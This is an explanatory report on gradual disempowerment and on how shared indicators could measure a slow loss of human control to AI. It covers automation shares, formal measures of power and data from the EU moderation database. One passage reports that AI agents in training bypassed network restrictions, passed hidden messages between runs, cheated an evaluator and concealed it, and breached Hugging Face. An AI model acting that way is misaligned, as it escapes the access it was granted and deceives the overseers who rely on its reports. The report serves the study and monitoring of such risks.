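# Measuring a slow loss of human control to AI: shared indicators and periodic international assessment

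## What a slow loss of human control is

A slow loss of human control is a cumulative decline in people's ability to steer the institutions they live under, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over their labour and their decisions. It can happen without any AI system rebelling or malfunctioning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described something similar in 2002, as did the AI researcher Paul Christiano in 2019. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) gave the argument its present form and its name.

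"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people could lose their say over the economy, culture and government through a long run of ordinary decisions to use AI because it is cheaper and better. Most work on catastrophic risk from AI instead concerns deliberate misuse or a system that turns against its operators. The paper argues that the loss could become permanent and could plausibly end in human extinction. This is a forecast based on argument. The paper does not claim to have measured such a loss, and it lists detecting and quantifying one as work still to be done. For climate change, another slow process, governments agreed on what to measure and set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to review the evidence every few years. Whether anything comparable could work for AI depends first on what there is to detect.

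### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that economies, states and cultures roughly deliver what people want, though with many failures. People bring this about partly on purpose, through explicit influence such as voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Implicit influence arises because these systems need human work, money and attention, so they cannot stray too far from what keeps people alive and willing to contribute. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence explains much of why these systems serve people, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

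In their example, someone in a rich city can buy a coffee every morning because farmers, hauliers and baristas want the wages, and she can pay for it because an employer wants her labour. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and the share of GDP that goes to labour has stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms therefore have to satisfy people both as workers and as customers.

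Rulers have also depended on people for taxes, military service and clerical work, and the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed states toward more responsive institutions. Clerks and police officers can work slowly or refuse an order, which restrains dictators as well as elected governments. Culture's dependence on people is the least obvious. Ideas have always survived and spread through human minds, so beliefs that ruined the people who held them tended to die out.

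The best real-world evidence for this part of the argument is rentier states, which rely more on oil revenue or similar income than on taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that became more independent of their people because they needed less from them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and stayed one afterwards, which suggests that institutions can outlive the need that produced them, at least for some decades. Oil states also still need human soldiers and officials. AI could remove several of these needs at once, and no historical case shows what would follow.

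Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the surrounding judgement to people. A calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to know which sum to do. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may become a better and cheaper substitute for nearly all human thinking. If it does, a firm that keeps people in every decision will be slower and more expensive than its rivals, and a country that insists on human administrators may fall behind its neighbours. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, similarly argues that once people only slow the business down, managers and owners have a strong reason to give up control. Students and employers who see this coming will stop investing in skills that a machine is about to have, which will bring the switch sooner. Where a market or a state already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that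 reward more effectively than people did.

The whole argument depends on this step. If AI still needs skilled people to work alongside it, employers and governments will still need them too, and implicit influence will survive. By the paper's own figures, the labour share had not yet changed when the paper was written.

The three systems can correct one another, since governments regulate firms, voters replace governments and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the same channels can carry harmful influence just as well. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence legislators and public attitudes. Suppose firms replace much of their staff with AI. Profits grow while wages shrink as a share of income, and the firms have more to spend on lobbying and on the media that people see. The rules become more favorable to automation. The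 government comes to depend on taxes from AI profits, and politicians lose a reason to heed citizens whose work now brings in little revenue. Those citizens find it harder to win protection for their wages, and firms replace more of them.

Remedies can also strengthen the loop. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, people can eat, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. The paper calls this shifting the burden, because the economy's problem becomes the state's, and the state is under the same pressures. The paper does not estimate how strong each link in the loop is, and argument alone cannot show whether the links are strong enough for the loop to keep growing or so weak that it would fade out.

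### Relative and absolute disempowerment

The loss can come in two degrees. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than today, while their share of influence shrinks. Labour's share of GDP falls toward zero, but people live on dividends, public transfers or a basic income. Crime and petty corruption may fall, and public services may improve. Elections continue, though politicians rely on AI to advise them on what to legislate, to draft the laws, and to find out what the law already is. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more elaborate art and reach more people than ever, but are marginal within the states around them.

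In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, even though their society is rich by economic measures. AI systems could outbid households for land, energy and raw materials. Once people are a small part of the market, suppliers could stop selling goods that only people want. Laws could grow so complicated that nobody can follow them without an AI's help.

The distinction matters for early warning because many of the statistics that governments already publish would improve during the relative stage. In a simplified model in the paper, inspired by simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. A finance ministry that tracked only wages would see improvement until late in the process. Food prices and poverty rates would show the absolute stage clearly enough, but by then people would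 have lost much of the economic and political power they would need to reverse it. A useful warning has to come earlier, from measures of people's influence rather than their welfare.

### Why incident reports miss it

When officials speak of losing control of AI, they usually mean something more sudden. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), uses the phrase for a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026. Their definition fits what can be called acute loss of control, in which operators either can or cannot control a particular system at any given moment.

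The Panel was writing about a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* (2026) attributes the break-in to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, which OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity problems. Between May and July 2026, without anyone directing the individual steps, the agents bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

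An event like that gets reported. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which soon had several entries on the breach. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) counts it as an incident because an AI system took part, its malfunction and unauthorised use directly caused the hack, and the harm had actually happened. An entry from four days earlier, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classifies the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure. These entries are partly machine-written, and the OECD does not present them as its official view. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* compares the breach with a list of warning signs for loss of control. Among the signs it finds are an agent acquiring resources without authority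 and an agent pursuing a goal its makers had not intended, both of which describe how a single system behaves.

Incident reporting has gaps even for the distinct events it is designed to record. OpenAI failed to notice the attack for days, and the UN Panel observes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Reporting can still work for such events because someone can name a date, a system at fault and a victim, but a slow loss of control may have none of these.

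### Ten years in a tax office

A hypothetical tax office has 3,000 assessors. In the first year it buys software that ranks returns by risk, so assessors can check the riskiest first. Errors fall. In the second year it accepts the simplest returns without human review, and taxpayers are pleased because refunds arrive in days. By the fourth year the software also proposes outcomes for difficult returns, and an assessor approves or changes them. An audit finds that the proposals are right more often than the assessors are, so the office cuts the time it allows per case. In the fifth year the office does not replace the assessors who retire, and the training college closes for lack of students.

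Taxpayers have meanwhile started to file and object through AI assistants, and the number of objections triples. The remaining staff cannot read them all, so in the sixth year software reads them and drafts the replies. With software on both sides, complexity no longer makes much extra work for anybody, and the tax code grows to several times its old length because the new rules are fairer in individual cases. In the eighth year the finance minister asks for ways to close a budget gap. The office's AI works through two hundred options in an afternoon and puts the best three on one page, and the minister picks one of them.

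In the tenth year, after an election, a new minister wants the office to go easier on people with irregular earnings. She can give the order, and the software will follow it. But the same software also defines irregular earnings, estimates what leniency would cost, drafts the rule and later reports on whether the office applied it. None of the 200 remaining staff has assessed a return by hand in years, so she has no independent way to tell whether she has changed anything.

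None of the events in those ten years belongs in an incident database. The software always worked as instructed, nobody broke a rule, and every step had a good reason. Some of the steps, like the quick refunds, took away nothing that anyone would want back, since using more AI in an office doesn't necessarily reduce control over it. The office never met the UN Panel's definition of lost control, because an official could order the software to stop at any time, but by the end, stopping it would have meant that the country assessed no taxes.

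Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND policy researcher who has modelled this kind of erosion with the mathematician Alvin Moon, explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* that each delegation may make perfect sense, but thousands or millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything. People can drop out of a decision, as the assessors did, an AI can in effect join the group that decides, or an AI can choose which options people see. Boudreaux calls the last of these agenda control, and it is the position of the minister with three options on a page. He considers it the subtlest because people don't notice the absence of options they were never shown. He advises watching trends over time.

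### Indicators, assessments and the question

An indicator is a number, defined in advance and collected repeatedly, that stands for something nobody can observe directly. For control, one indicator could be the fraction of tax returns that an office settles without a person looking at the case. Ten years of that figure would show the invented office changing. Two countries' figures are hard to compare, however, if one counts a return as decided by a person whenever an official clicks "approve" and the other only when the official has opened the file. A harmonised indicator is one that different countries collect with the same definition, unit and method, so that the results can be compared. Experts then interpret the results in an assessment, a structured review of the existing evidence in which they state what they know, how confidently, and where they disagree. The IPCC does this for climate,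 and the UN Panel has made a start for AI with its *Preliminary Report*.

*UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports that 22 countries declared in September 2026 that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". That promise is hard to keep, and violations are hard to detect, without a way to tell whether human direction is shrinking. Even with that knowledge, one country acting alone can do little. If competition drives the decline, a government that sees it and holds back may fall behind rivals that press on. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to fail unless many countries adopt them.

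The question is whether countries could together see this happening in time to act. In the tax office, that would have meant some time before the training college closed.

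## What an indicator of lost control has to measure

If the invented tax office had published a yearly figure for how much AI it used, the figure would have risen every year, including the second, when taxpayers got their refunds sooner, and the tenth, when a minister could not find out whether her order had changed anything. A reader with only that figure could not have told the good year from the bad one. An indicator of lost control has to detect what was different about the tenth year, and it helps to separate four things that people often treat as one.

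### Use, delegation, dependence and loss of control

An office uses AI when its staff apply it to their work, as the assessors did when software ranked the returns and they still opened the files. It delegates when the AI decides individual cases instead of a person. It depends on AI to the degree that its work would stop, or fall below an acceptable level, if it lost the AI. People have lost control when they can no longer steer what the office does, even if they still sign the orders.

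In the tax office these came one after another, but they don't have to occur together. Passport gates at an airport let through thousands of travellers a day without an officer deciding, but the airport does not depend on the gates if officers still staff the desks next to them. A hospital depends completely on its electricity supply, but the power company does not decide whom it treats. A ministry could lose control even if AI made none of its decisions, if every official reads only the summary that the same model has written. Its automation share, the fraction of decisions made without a person deciding the case, would be zero.

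Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise treat delegation as harmless in itself, since people who hand over decisions may keep the right to take them back, a substitute to switch to, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Under the paper's definition, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to regain it. The analysis is conceptual and puts no number on either condition, but the second matters for measurement because a count of delegated decisions does not show whether people could regain that influence.

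Researchers who study power inside households have faced a similar problem. IFPRI's *New working paper when is there power in not deciding* (2025), a notice from a food-policy research institute, describes a study of more than 1,800 adults in rural Kenya by Marya Hillesland, Cheryl Doss and colleagues. Some participants stayed out of a decision because they trusted someone else to respect their wishes, which left them time for other things. Others got their way by persuasion. A survey that asked only who had made the decision would have missed both kinds of power. The comparison with AI is limited, because a wife who trusts her husband's choice can usually see how it turned out, while the minister in the tenth year could not.

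*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems, as a train passenger chooses where to get off without driving the train. In the tax office, officials kept the off switch but lost their hold on tax policy. An indicator should therefore track the outcomes people want to influence, because whether they have a working off switch is weak evidence of whether they have control.

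The kind of loss matters too. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, in which AI systems exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's power to get what they want; and disenfranchisement, in which AI plays the key role in determining humanity's future. The case of the minister with three options on a page is closest to disenfranchisement, since nobody coerced her or undermined her power to get what she wanted.

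### The programmer who writes no code

The short online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects to most of the measures proposed so far. It argues that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, that does not necessarily mean anyone has lost power in an important sense, and many people will see it as a good thing.

Imagine a programmer who has AI write all her code and now finishes ten applications a year instead of one. She chooses what to build, tries it out and discards what she dislikes. A colleague also has AI write all his code, but he can no longer tell whether it does what he asked, and the AI drafts the specifications as well. A survey of AI adoption would record 100% for both. The post recommends interpreting adoption figures alongside other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in that particular way. It also suggests some signs that might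 distinguish the two programmers better.

An indicator of lost control has to measure, among other things, whether people can predict the important features of what a system will do. The post gives the example of an artist, who has power if she can realise a particular vision, whereas prompting today's AI for pictures is closer to choosing among what it offers. A reply to the post uses the example of a piano, which lets a player make music that her voice never could. Writing sound waves directly in computer code can produce any sound, but it does not empower her in the same way.

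An office could test this with little effort by asking staff to forecast the software's decisions on a sample of cases and scoring the forecasts. But predicting a system's decisions is an imperfect measure of control over it. A claimant may correctly predict that the system will refuse her and be unable to change the decision, and a patient often cannot predict what a good doctor will advise. If the software becomes better than the staff at their work, their forecasts will get worse even when it does exactly what they would want.

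Another sign is that people say they have lost power. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first systematic large-scale study of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. They found that assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and that some users appeared to follow them word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority over them. In data from user feedback, the share of conversations with the potential to disempower rose over time, for reasons the study could not establish. EDUCAUSE Review's *GenAI and Creeping Cognitive Displacement Syndrome* highlights the study's finding that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower more highly than ordinary ones.

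That is a problem for self-report, since the people most at risk may be the most satisfied. It doesn't rule out self-report, because approving of a conversation is different from telling an interviewer that you have a say in your own life, and *Who's in Charge?* covers only individuals in particular situations, not firms or governments. But a survey in which people report feeling more in control every year would be poor evidence that they are.

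The post's remaining sign is rubber-stamping, when the people meant to check an AI's decisions approve them without looking. Inspectors can expose it with seeded-error tests, which slip in cases a reviewer should catch. Another reply points out that such tests find the failures their designers expect. A reviewer may spot the mistake but keep quiet because she fears liability, or report it to an office that takes months to respond.

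### Two formal measures of power

Information theory offers a definition that doesn't require interviews. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a quantity they called empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, introduce it by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes, even with no bottle to open, because owning one gives them more options.

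The definition treats a person's actions as messages and the later state of the world as what arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information, in bits, that her actions could carry about later outcomes. It is the maximum of I(A; S′) over every way she might choose her actions, where A is her action, S′ is the state that follows, and I, the mutual information, is how much knowing one of them reveals about the other. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes she can produce and tell apart.

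An official who can approve a claim, reject it, reduce it or send it to audit can bring about four distinct outcomes, so she has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If the case ends in the decision a model has already made, whichever option she chooses, there is only one outcome and her empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) states the general rule that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state.

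In an intermediate case, the software replaces her choice with an approval half of the time, whatever she pressed. The same formula then gives about 0.8 bits, so her empowerment has fallen by 60%, although she still gets her way at least half of the time.

The measure also captures some agenda control. A minister who can choose among two hundred distinct options has 7.6 bits of empowerment, and one who can choose among three has 1.6. But as Salge and colleagues stress, empowerment measures what a person could do, whether or not she does it. A minister who is shown three options but could ask for the other 197 still has 7.6 bits, and the figure would not change even if ministers stopped asking.

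Turner and colleagues proposed a different quantity, POWER, which is the average value a person could achieve over many possible goals. Suppose the official has four possible goals, one for each outcome, and scores 1 when she gets what she wants and 0 when she does not. With working buttons she can achieve whichever goal she has, so her POWER is 1. If the model always decides, its decision still matches one of the four goals, so her POWER is 0.25. POWER therefore needs a baseline, because someone with no influence can still get what she wants by chance.

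Empowerment and POWER both measure what a person could do if she knew the effect of every action available to her, so they can overstate the control of someone who doesn't. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of a remote control for the universe whose buttons have no labels. Its owner would have an enormous score on both measures, although she isn't particularly empowered.

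In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove versions of this for empowerment. They compare it with Heitzig and Potham's measure of how likely a person would be to reach each goal she might have, if she tried. This measure uses a model of how she actually behaves rather than assuming that she always makes the best choice. The official's case shows how far the measures can diverge.

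| What the official faces | Empowerment | POWER | Goals she would reach by trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons, four outcomes, correct labels | 2 bits | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Every button ends in the model's decision | 0 bits | 0.25 | 1 of 4, by luck |
| Four buttons, four outcomes, every label wrong | 2 bits | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| The model decides; she picks one of eight letter layouts | 3 bits | 0.25 | 1 of 4, by luck |

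An official who only chooses the layout of a letter can have more empowerment than one who decides the case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that this gap can be arbitrarily large, because empowerment doesn't depend on which outcomes people care about. People who reliably reach their goals by trying must have at least a certain amount of empowerment, but high empowerment doesn't guarantee that they can reach their goals. In their simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment correlated with the ability to reach goals, but the two measures agreed on which situation was best only about half the time.

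The same paper also offers a measure closer to an indicator that an office could collect. It derives a minimum level of influence from two statistics in a system's logs: how often people who pursue a goal achieve it, and how often chance alone would have achieved it. For the official whose buttons do nothing, both rates are 25%, so the minimum is correctly zero. To use this measure, an office would have to record what people were trying to achieve before the software answered them, and few offices have a reason to do that.

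The theory models one person, one robot and a fixed list of goals, which is far simpler than a country. Whoever writes the list can raise the score by including only goals that the system already serves. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also builds metrics of human power, but it does not examine people's ability to influence one another's power, a large part of politics. It also warns that an AI with the objective of raising such a metric might manipulate people's beliefs, so the metric is safer as a measure for people to read than as a target for an AI.

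*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) compares a person with her earlier self. Its index is what she could have attained alone at the start minus what she attains after taking an AI's advice over time. The programmer with ten applications would score below zero, which means a gain. This index comes closest to what a statistician would want, but it requires someone to have measured what people could do alone before they started relying on AI. It also leaves out the possibility that the AI changes what they want.

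### The case that this is ordinary progress

All of this assumes there is a loss of control to detect. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the best-known reasons for doubting this in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They still consider AI important. According to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), they see it as a general-purpose technology like electricity, the car and the internet.

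Part of their case concerns speed. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan distinguishes new methods, the products built on them, early adoption, and the later stage when people adapt to the products. A large language model is a method and an AI code editor is a product, and he argues that testing the model does not establish whether the product is useful. An essay published by O'Reilly argues from history that adoption sets the pace of change, and that economic, social and infrastructure limits slow adoption. For example, a tax authority may have to get the law changed, retrain its staff and survive a court appeal before it can let software make decisions.

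The other part is about what people do once AI has arrived. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that control rests mainly with people and organisations, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's jobs. They exclude "superintelligent" AI because they consider the usual conception of it incoherent. On their view, the assessors who stopped assessing returns and started supervising software had moved up, much as weavers once moved from working one loom to minding several. A rising automation share would be a sign of higher productivity rather than a warning, since nearly every useful machine of the last two centuries also raised it.

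*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming, openly or not, that AI will go on improving without interruption. A commenter on the online version of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues finds the dynamics it describes plausible, but expects them to concentrate power in a few humans, or in AI systems with aims of their own, rather than disempower everyone. If power did concentrate in a few humans, a country's average level of human influence could hold steady while most of its people lost theirs.

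Carnegie Endowment's *The AI Labor Debate* puts Narayanan and Kapoor in a camp it calls "the patient", opposite "the alarmed", and identifies the pace of AI and the barriers to adopting it as one of the two main points in dispute. Slow adoption would postpone the loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe and give governments longer to measure a baseline, but it would not by itself prevent that loss. The claim about supervision matters much more than pace here. If people who supervise AI still decide what happens, the sceptics are right, however much of the work AI does.

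That claim can be tested. The 200 people left in the tax office were all supervisors, so by job title the sceptics' forecast had come true there. But they had control only if their supervision changed outcomes and they could have taken the work back. If supervisors in many countries keep catching errors and changing results as the automation share rises, that will be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The same data would count against their view if supervisors stopped making a difference, so sceptics also have a reason to want it collected.

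### Four tests

A candidate indicator has to distinguish losing control to AI from getting help from it, show whether people could reverse the change, mean the same thing in different countries, and stay hard to game.

The hardest requirement is probably distinguishing a loss of control from help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) lists this among the research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set, along with finding the thresholds past which human influence is critically compromised. A good indicator changes when people lose control but not when AI merely helps them. Adoption rates fail this test because they are the same for both programmers. Empowerment fails it in the case of the official with eight letter layouts. Perhaps no single number will pass. The practical question would then be which pairs of numbers can together rule out that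 AI is merely helping.

An indicator of lost control has to measure whether an institution can still reverse its delegation to AI, separately from how much it delegates. Two agencies may each let software settle 90% of their cases, while only one still has the staff, records and legal power to go back to doing the work by hand. *Gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* expresses fair confidence that each successful delegation encourages the next, but much less confidence that the result is worse than ordinary, useful offloading. If delegation does reinforce itself, an indicator that measures only its current level will look reassuring until the agency can no longer return to manual work.

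Researchers who measure empowerment have disagreed about whether indicators can be compared across countries. According to GSDRC, a research-summary service, Alsop and Heinsohn concluded for the World Bank in 2005 that measurement should rest on locally defined variables, because the actors and relationships are unlikely to be the same in any two countries. Two years later, Solava Ibrahim and Sabina Alkire proposed internationally comparable indicators of agency and empowerment, in a paper that GSDRC also summarises. The World Bank's *Measuring agency in lower-income settings*, which draws on 38,000 respondents, warns that researchers developed and validated the usual scales in rich Western countries, and that applying them unchanged elsewhere risks measuring the wrong thing. Counts of tax returns are easier to compare across countries than answers about whether people feel in charge, but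 they measure control less directly.

People have a reason to game an indicator when they gain from changing it. An agency that has to report how many decisions its staff make can get the figure it wants by having someone click a button. A company that tunes its assistant to please users, hoping for better survey answers, might end up with more of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues worried about. A figure can stay accurate for years while nobody gains from changing it, so an indicator that passes a check for gaming in a pilot study may fail it once a budget or a treaty depends on the result.

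## Counting decisions made without a person

The most direct candidate indicator is the automation share. If a tax office settles 1,000,000 returns in a year, and software settles 700,000 of them with no assessor involved, the office's automation share for tax returns is 70%. The figure should be easy to collect, because software usually logs what it does.

Kulveit and colleagues write that people have so far delegated only a small number of economic choices, in areas such as product recommendation, trading and logistics, and that individual humans still guide most economic activity. They expect AI to make a growing share of economic decisions during relative disempowerment, when most people are still well off. A rise in the share of decisions made without a person could therefore be visible while wages and public services still look healthy.

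Two honest statisticians can study the same office, and one can report that 98% of its decisions were made without a person while the other reports 0%. They may disagree about what counts as one decision, when a person has decided, and how much weight each decision should get.

### Three choices behind the number

Suppose software checks 50 entries on a tax return and an assessor then signs off the whole return. Counting every check gives 50 automated decisions and one human decision, an automated share of 98%, while counting whole returns gives one human decision and an automated share of 0%. A workable rule is to count each outcome that the affected person could contest, such as a tax bill or a refused claim, as one decision. Under that rule, the return is the unit. The rule still misses some decisions, such as when software passes over a return it could have picked for audit, because the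 taxpayer has nothing to contest and probably never hears about it.

It is also hard to say when a person has decided. In the fourth year of the invented tax office, software proposed outcomes and an assessor approved or changed them. The office could count a case as decided by the assessor if she was able to step in, if she clicked "approve", if she opened the file before approving, or only if she formed her own view before she saw the proposal. For the same cases, the automation share could be 0% under the loosest rule and close to 100% under the strictest.

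Governments have a reason to prefer loose definitions of human involvement. The legal analysis *When is a decision automated?* notes that public administrations answer complaints about fundamental rights by arguing that the tool does not make the final decision, as happened with a British visa algorithm. It also cites the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, over which the government resigned in 2021, as a case where a process violated people's rights without being fully automated.

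The weighting can change the answer even more. Suppose a firm makes 1,000,000 automated decisions worth $20 each, such as small refunds, and 100 human decisions worth $5 million each, such as where to build a warehouse. Automated decisions make up 99.99% of the total by count but about 4% by value ($20 million of $520 million).

The two versions also respond differently to further automation. If the firm hands ten of its hundred large decisions to AI, the share by count rises only from 99.990% to 99.991%, while the share by value more than triples, from 3.8% to 13.5%. Once an institution has automated its small decisions, a plain count hardly reflects any later change.

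Monetary value is a poor way to weight many public decisions, however. A visa refusal has no obvious price, and weighting tax returns by value would let one rich person's return count as much as thousands of ordinary ones. Publishing the share of decisions made without a person separately for each kind of decision, by count and, where it makes sense, by value, is safer. A single national figure, though more convenient, would mostly reflect whichever organisation makes the most small decisions.

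### Europe's database of moderation decisions

The best existing source covers only the moderation of online content. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform that removes or restricts a user's content must send the user a "statement of reasons" and file it, without personal data, in a public database run by the European Commission. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, calls the database revolutionary compared with transparency reports or audits because it is updated continuously and lets outsiders analyse the raw data.

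The European Commission's *API and Schema* page lists the fields. A platform has to state which restriction it applied, when the restriction began, whether it relied on the law or its own terms, the type of content, the category of violation, what prompted it to look at the content, and which facts it relied on. Two required fields concern automation. "Automated detection" takes yes or no, and "automated decision" takes fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

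At the start of September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day. It listed 43% as fully automated.

That 43% is an unweighted count, and one company dominates it. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions* describes a dashboard that Maynard built from the Commission's monthly totals. He found that Google Shopping files the large majority of all statements, hundreds of millions a month, nearly all for product listings outside the marketplace's scope. In his view, almost any sum across platforms effectively measures Google Shopping. The 43% is therefore a poor measure of who decides what Europeans may say online.

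The database also omits decisions to leave a post up, because platforms file no statement for them, whether a filter or a moderator made the decision. The automation share therefore covers only restrictions, and it can change because a platform has changed what it allows, even if the platform still divides work between people and software in the same way.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines what the eight largest social media platforms put in the automation fields of all 630 million statements they filed for the second half of 2025. It compares these statements with each platform's reports on its own moderation, which followed a common template for the first time. The two sources should describe the same activity.

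| Platform | Statements filed | Automation according to the database | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 169 million | 91% fully automated | Its own report gives a similar automated share, but about half as many decisions again |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 99% partially automated, after detection by people | Its own report claims very high levels of full automation |
| Facebook | 184 million | None fully automated | Its own report describes extensive automated moderation |
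| Instagram | 53 million | None fully automated | Its own report describes extensive automated moderation |
| X | 0.2 million | Almost none automated | It handled practically all cases on the day the user posted the content |

The share of decisions counted as fully automated depends heavily on how platforms interpret "partially". If Pinterest had filed its partially automated decisions as fully automated, which is roughly how its own report describes them, the combined share for the eight platforms would have risen by about 27 percentage points without any change in how they moderate content. The schema lists the three values without defining them, and Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission for explicit definitions.

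Some platforms leave most of their decisions out of the database. X reported 20.9 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the database contains no statement for any of them. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on user content and filed 170,000 statements. For advertising, YouTube's report and the database agree almost exactly.

These problems have lasted for most of the database's life. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit, found that platforms filled in the same fields in different ways. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) reviewed the conflict between the reports and the database for X, Facebook and Instagram. The European Commission then standardised the reports from July 2025. According to its *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity*, the reports and the database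 now share categories, so anyone can check one against the other. This reform allowed Trujillo and colleagues to find the mismatches, but did not remove them.

There is little evidence of deliberate concealment, though it remains a possible explanation. X received the worst score of the eight for its database entries but tied for the best score for its report. The researchers suspect that separate teams prepare the two. A company that wanted to hide its automation would probably have hidden it in both places.

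An outsider cannot settle the matter by looking at the cases, because the database does not hold the moderated content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which tests what different decision records preserve, finds nothing in the schema that would let a reader reconstruct the decision from the record. The paper does not treat this as a defect, because the database exists to provide transparency at scale and has to exclude personal data. But an indicator of control that used the automation field would depend on platforms filling it in accurately.

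The Commission's storage rules also make it hard to study a slow process. Statements stay searchable for 180 days and downloadable for 18 months, and the public dashboard keeps only aggregated statistics, for five years. The invented tax office took ten years to reach the point where a minister could not check her own order. Researchers who want a ten-year series will have to start keeping their own copies now.

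Despite these faults, the database shows that hundreds of organisations can report billions of individual decisions once a law requires it. A tax or benefits office could probably fill in the same two fields for each case at little cost.

### Registers of government algorithms

Few governments ask that of their own offices. Their public registers list tools, without showing how many cases each tool decides.

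Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body describes an algorithmic tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions about citizens. The government introduced it in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments and arm's-length bodies in 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, counts 125 published records as of spring 2026. It also reports that the government met its target for the end of 2025, which was to publish a record for every in-scope tool it had identified in departments as of March that year. The target did not cover arm's-length bodies or tools that departments had failed to identify. Without an independent count of the tools in use, it is hard to tell what share of them the 125 records cover.

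The American inventory is much longer. Each year federal agencies list their AI "use cases", the specific scenarios in which they use AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 for 2025 from 41 agencies, up 69% in a year. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives almost the same total, 3,611, but from 56 agencies and with a rise of 105%. The growth rates differ because Global Government Forum starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,100.

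Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA's reported uses jumped from 18 to 425. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman says the agency's actual use had not changed much, but it had begun to list research projects that it previously left out. By Brookings' figures, NASA accounts for more than a quarter of the year's increase. Brookings thinks the total also reflects real expansion, which seems likely, but nobody can say how much.

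The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventory, leaves large areas out of it. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and most basic and applied research. It also lets agencies report 20 common commercial uses collectively, by certifying that they exist. These include drafting briefings, summarising the key points of long reports and sorting incoming email. In such uses, AI can determine what an official sees, as the software did when it gave the finance minister three options. An agency where every senior official read only AI summaries could report this in one line.

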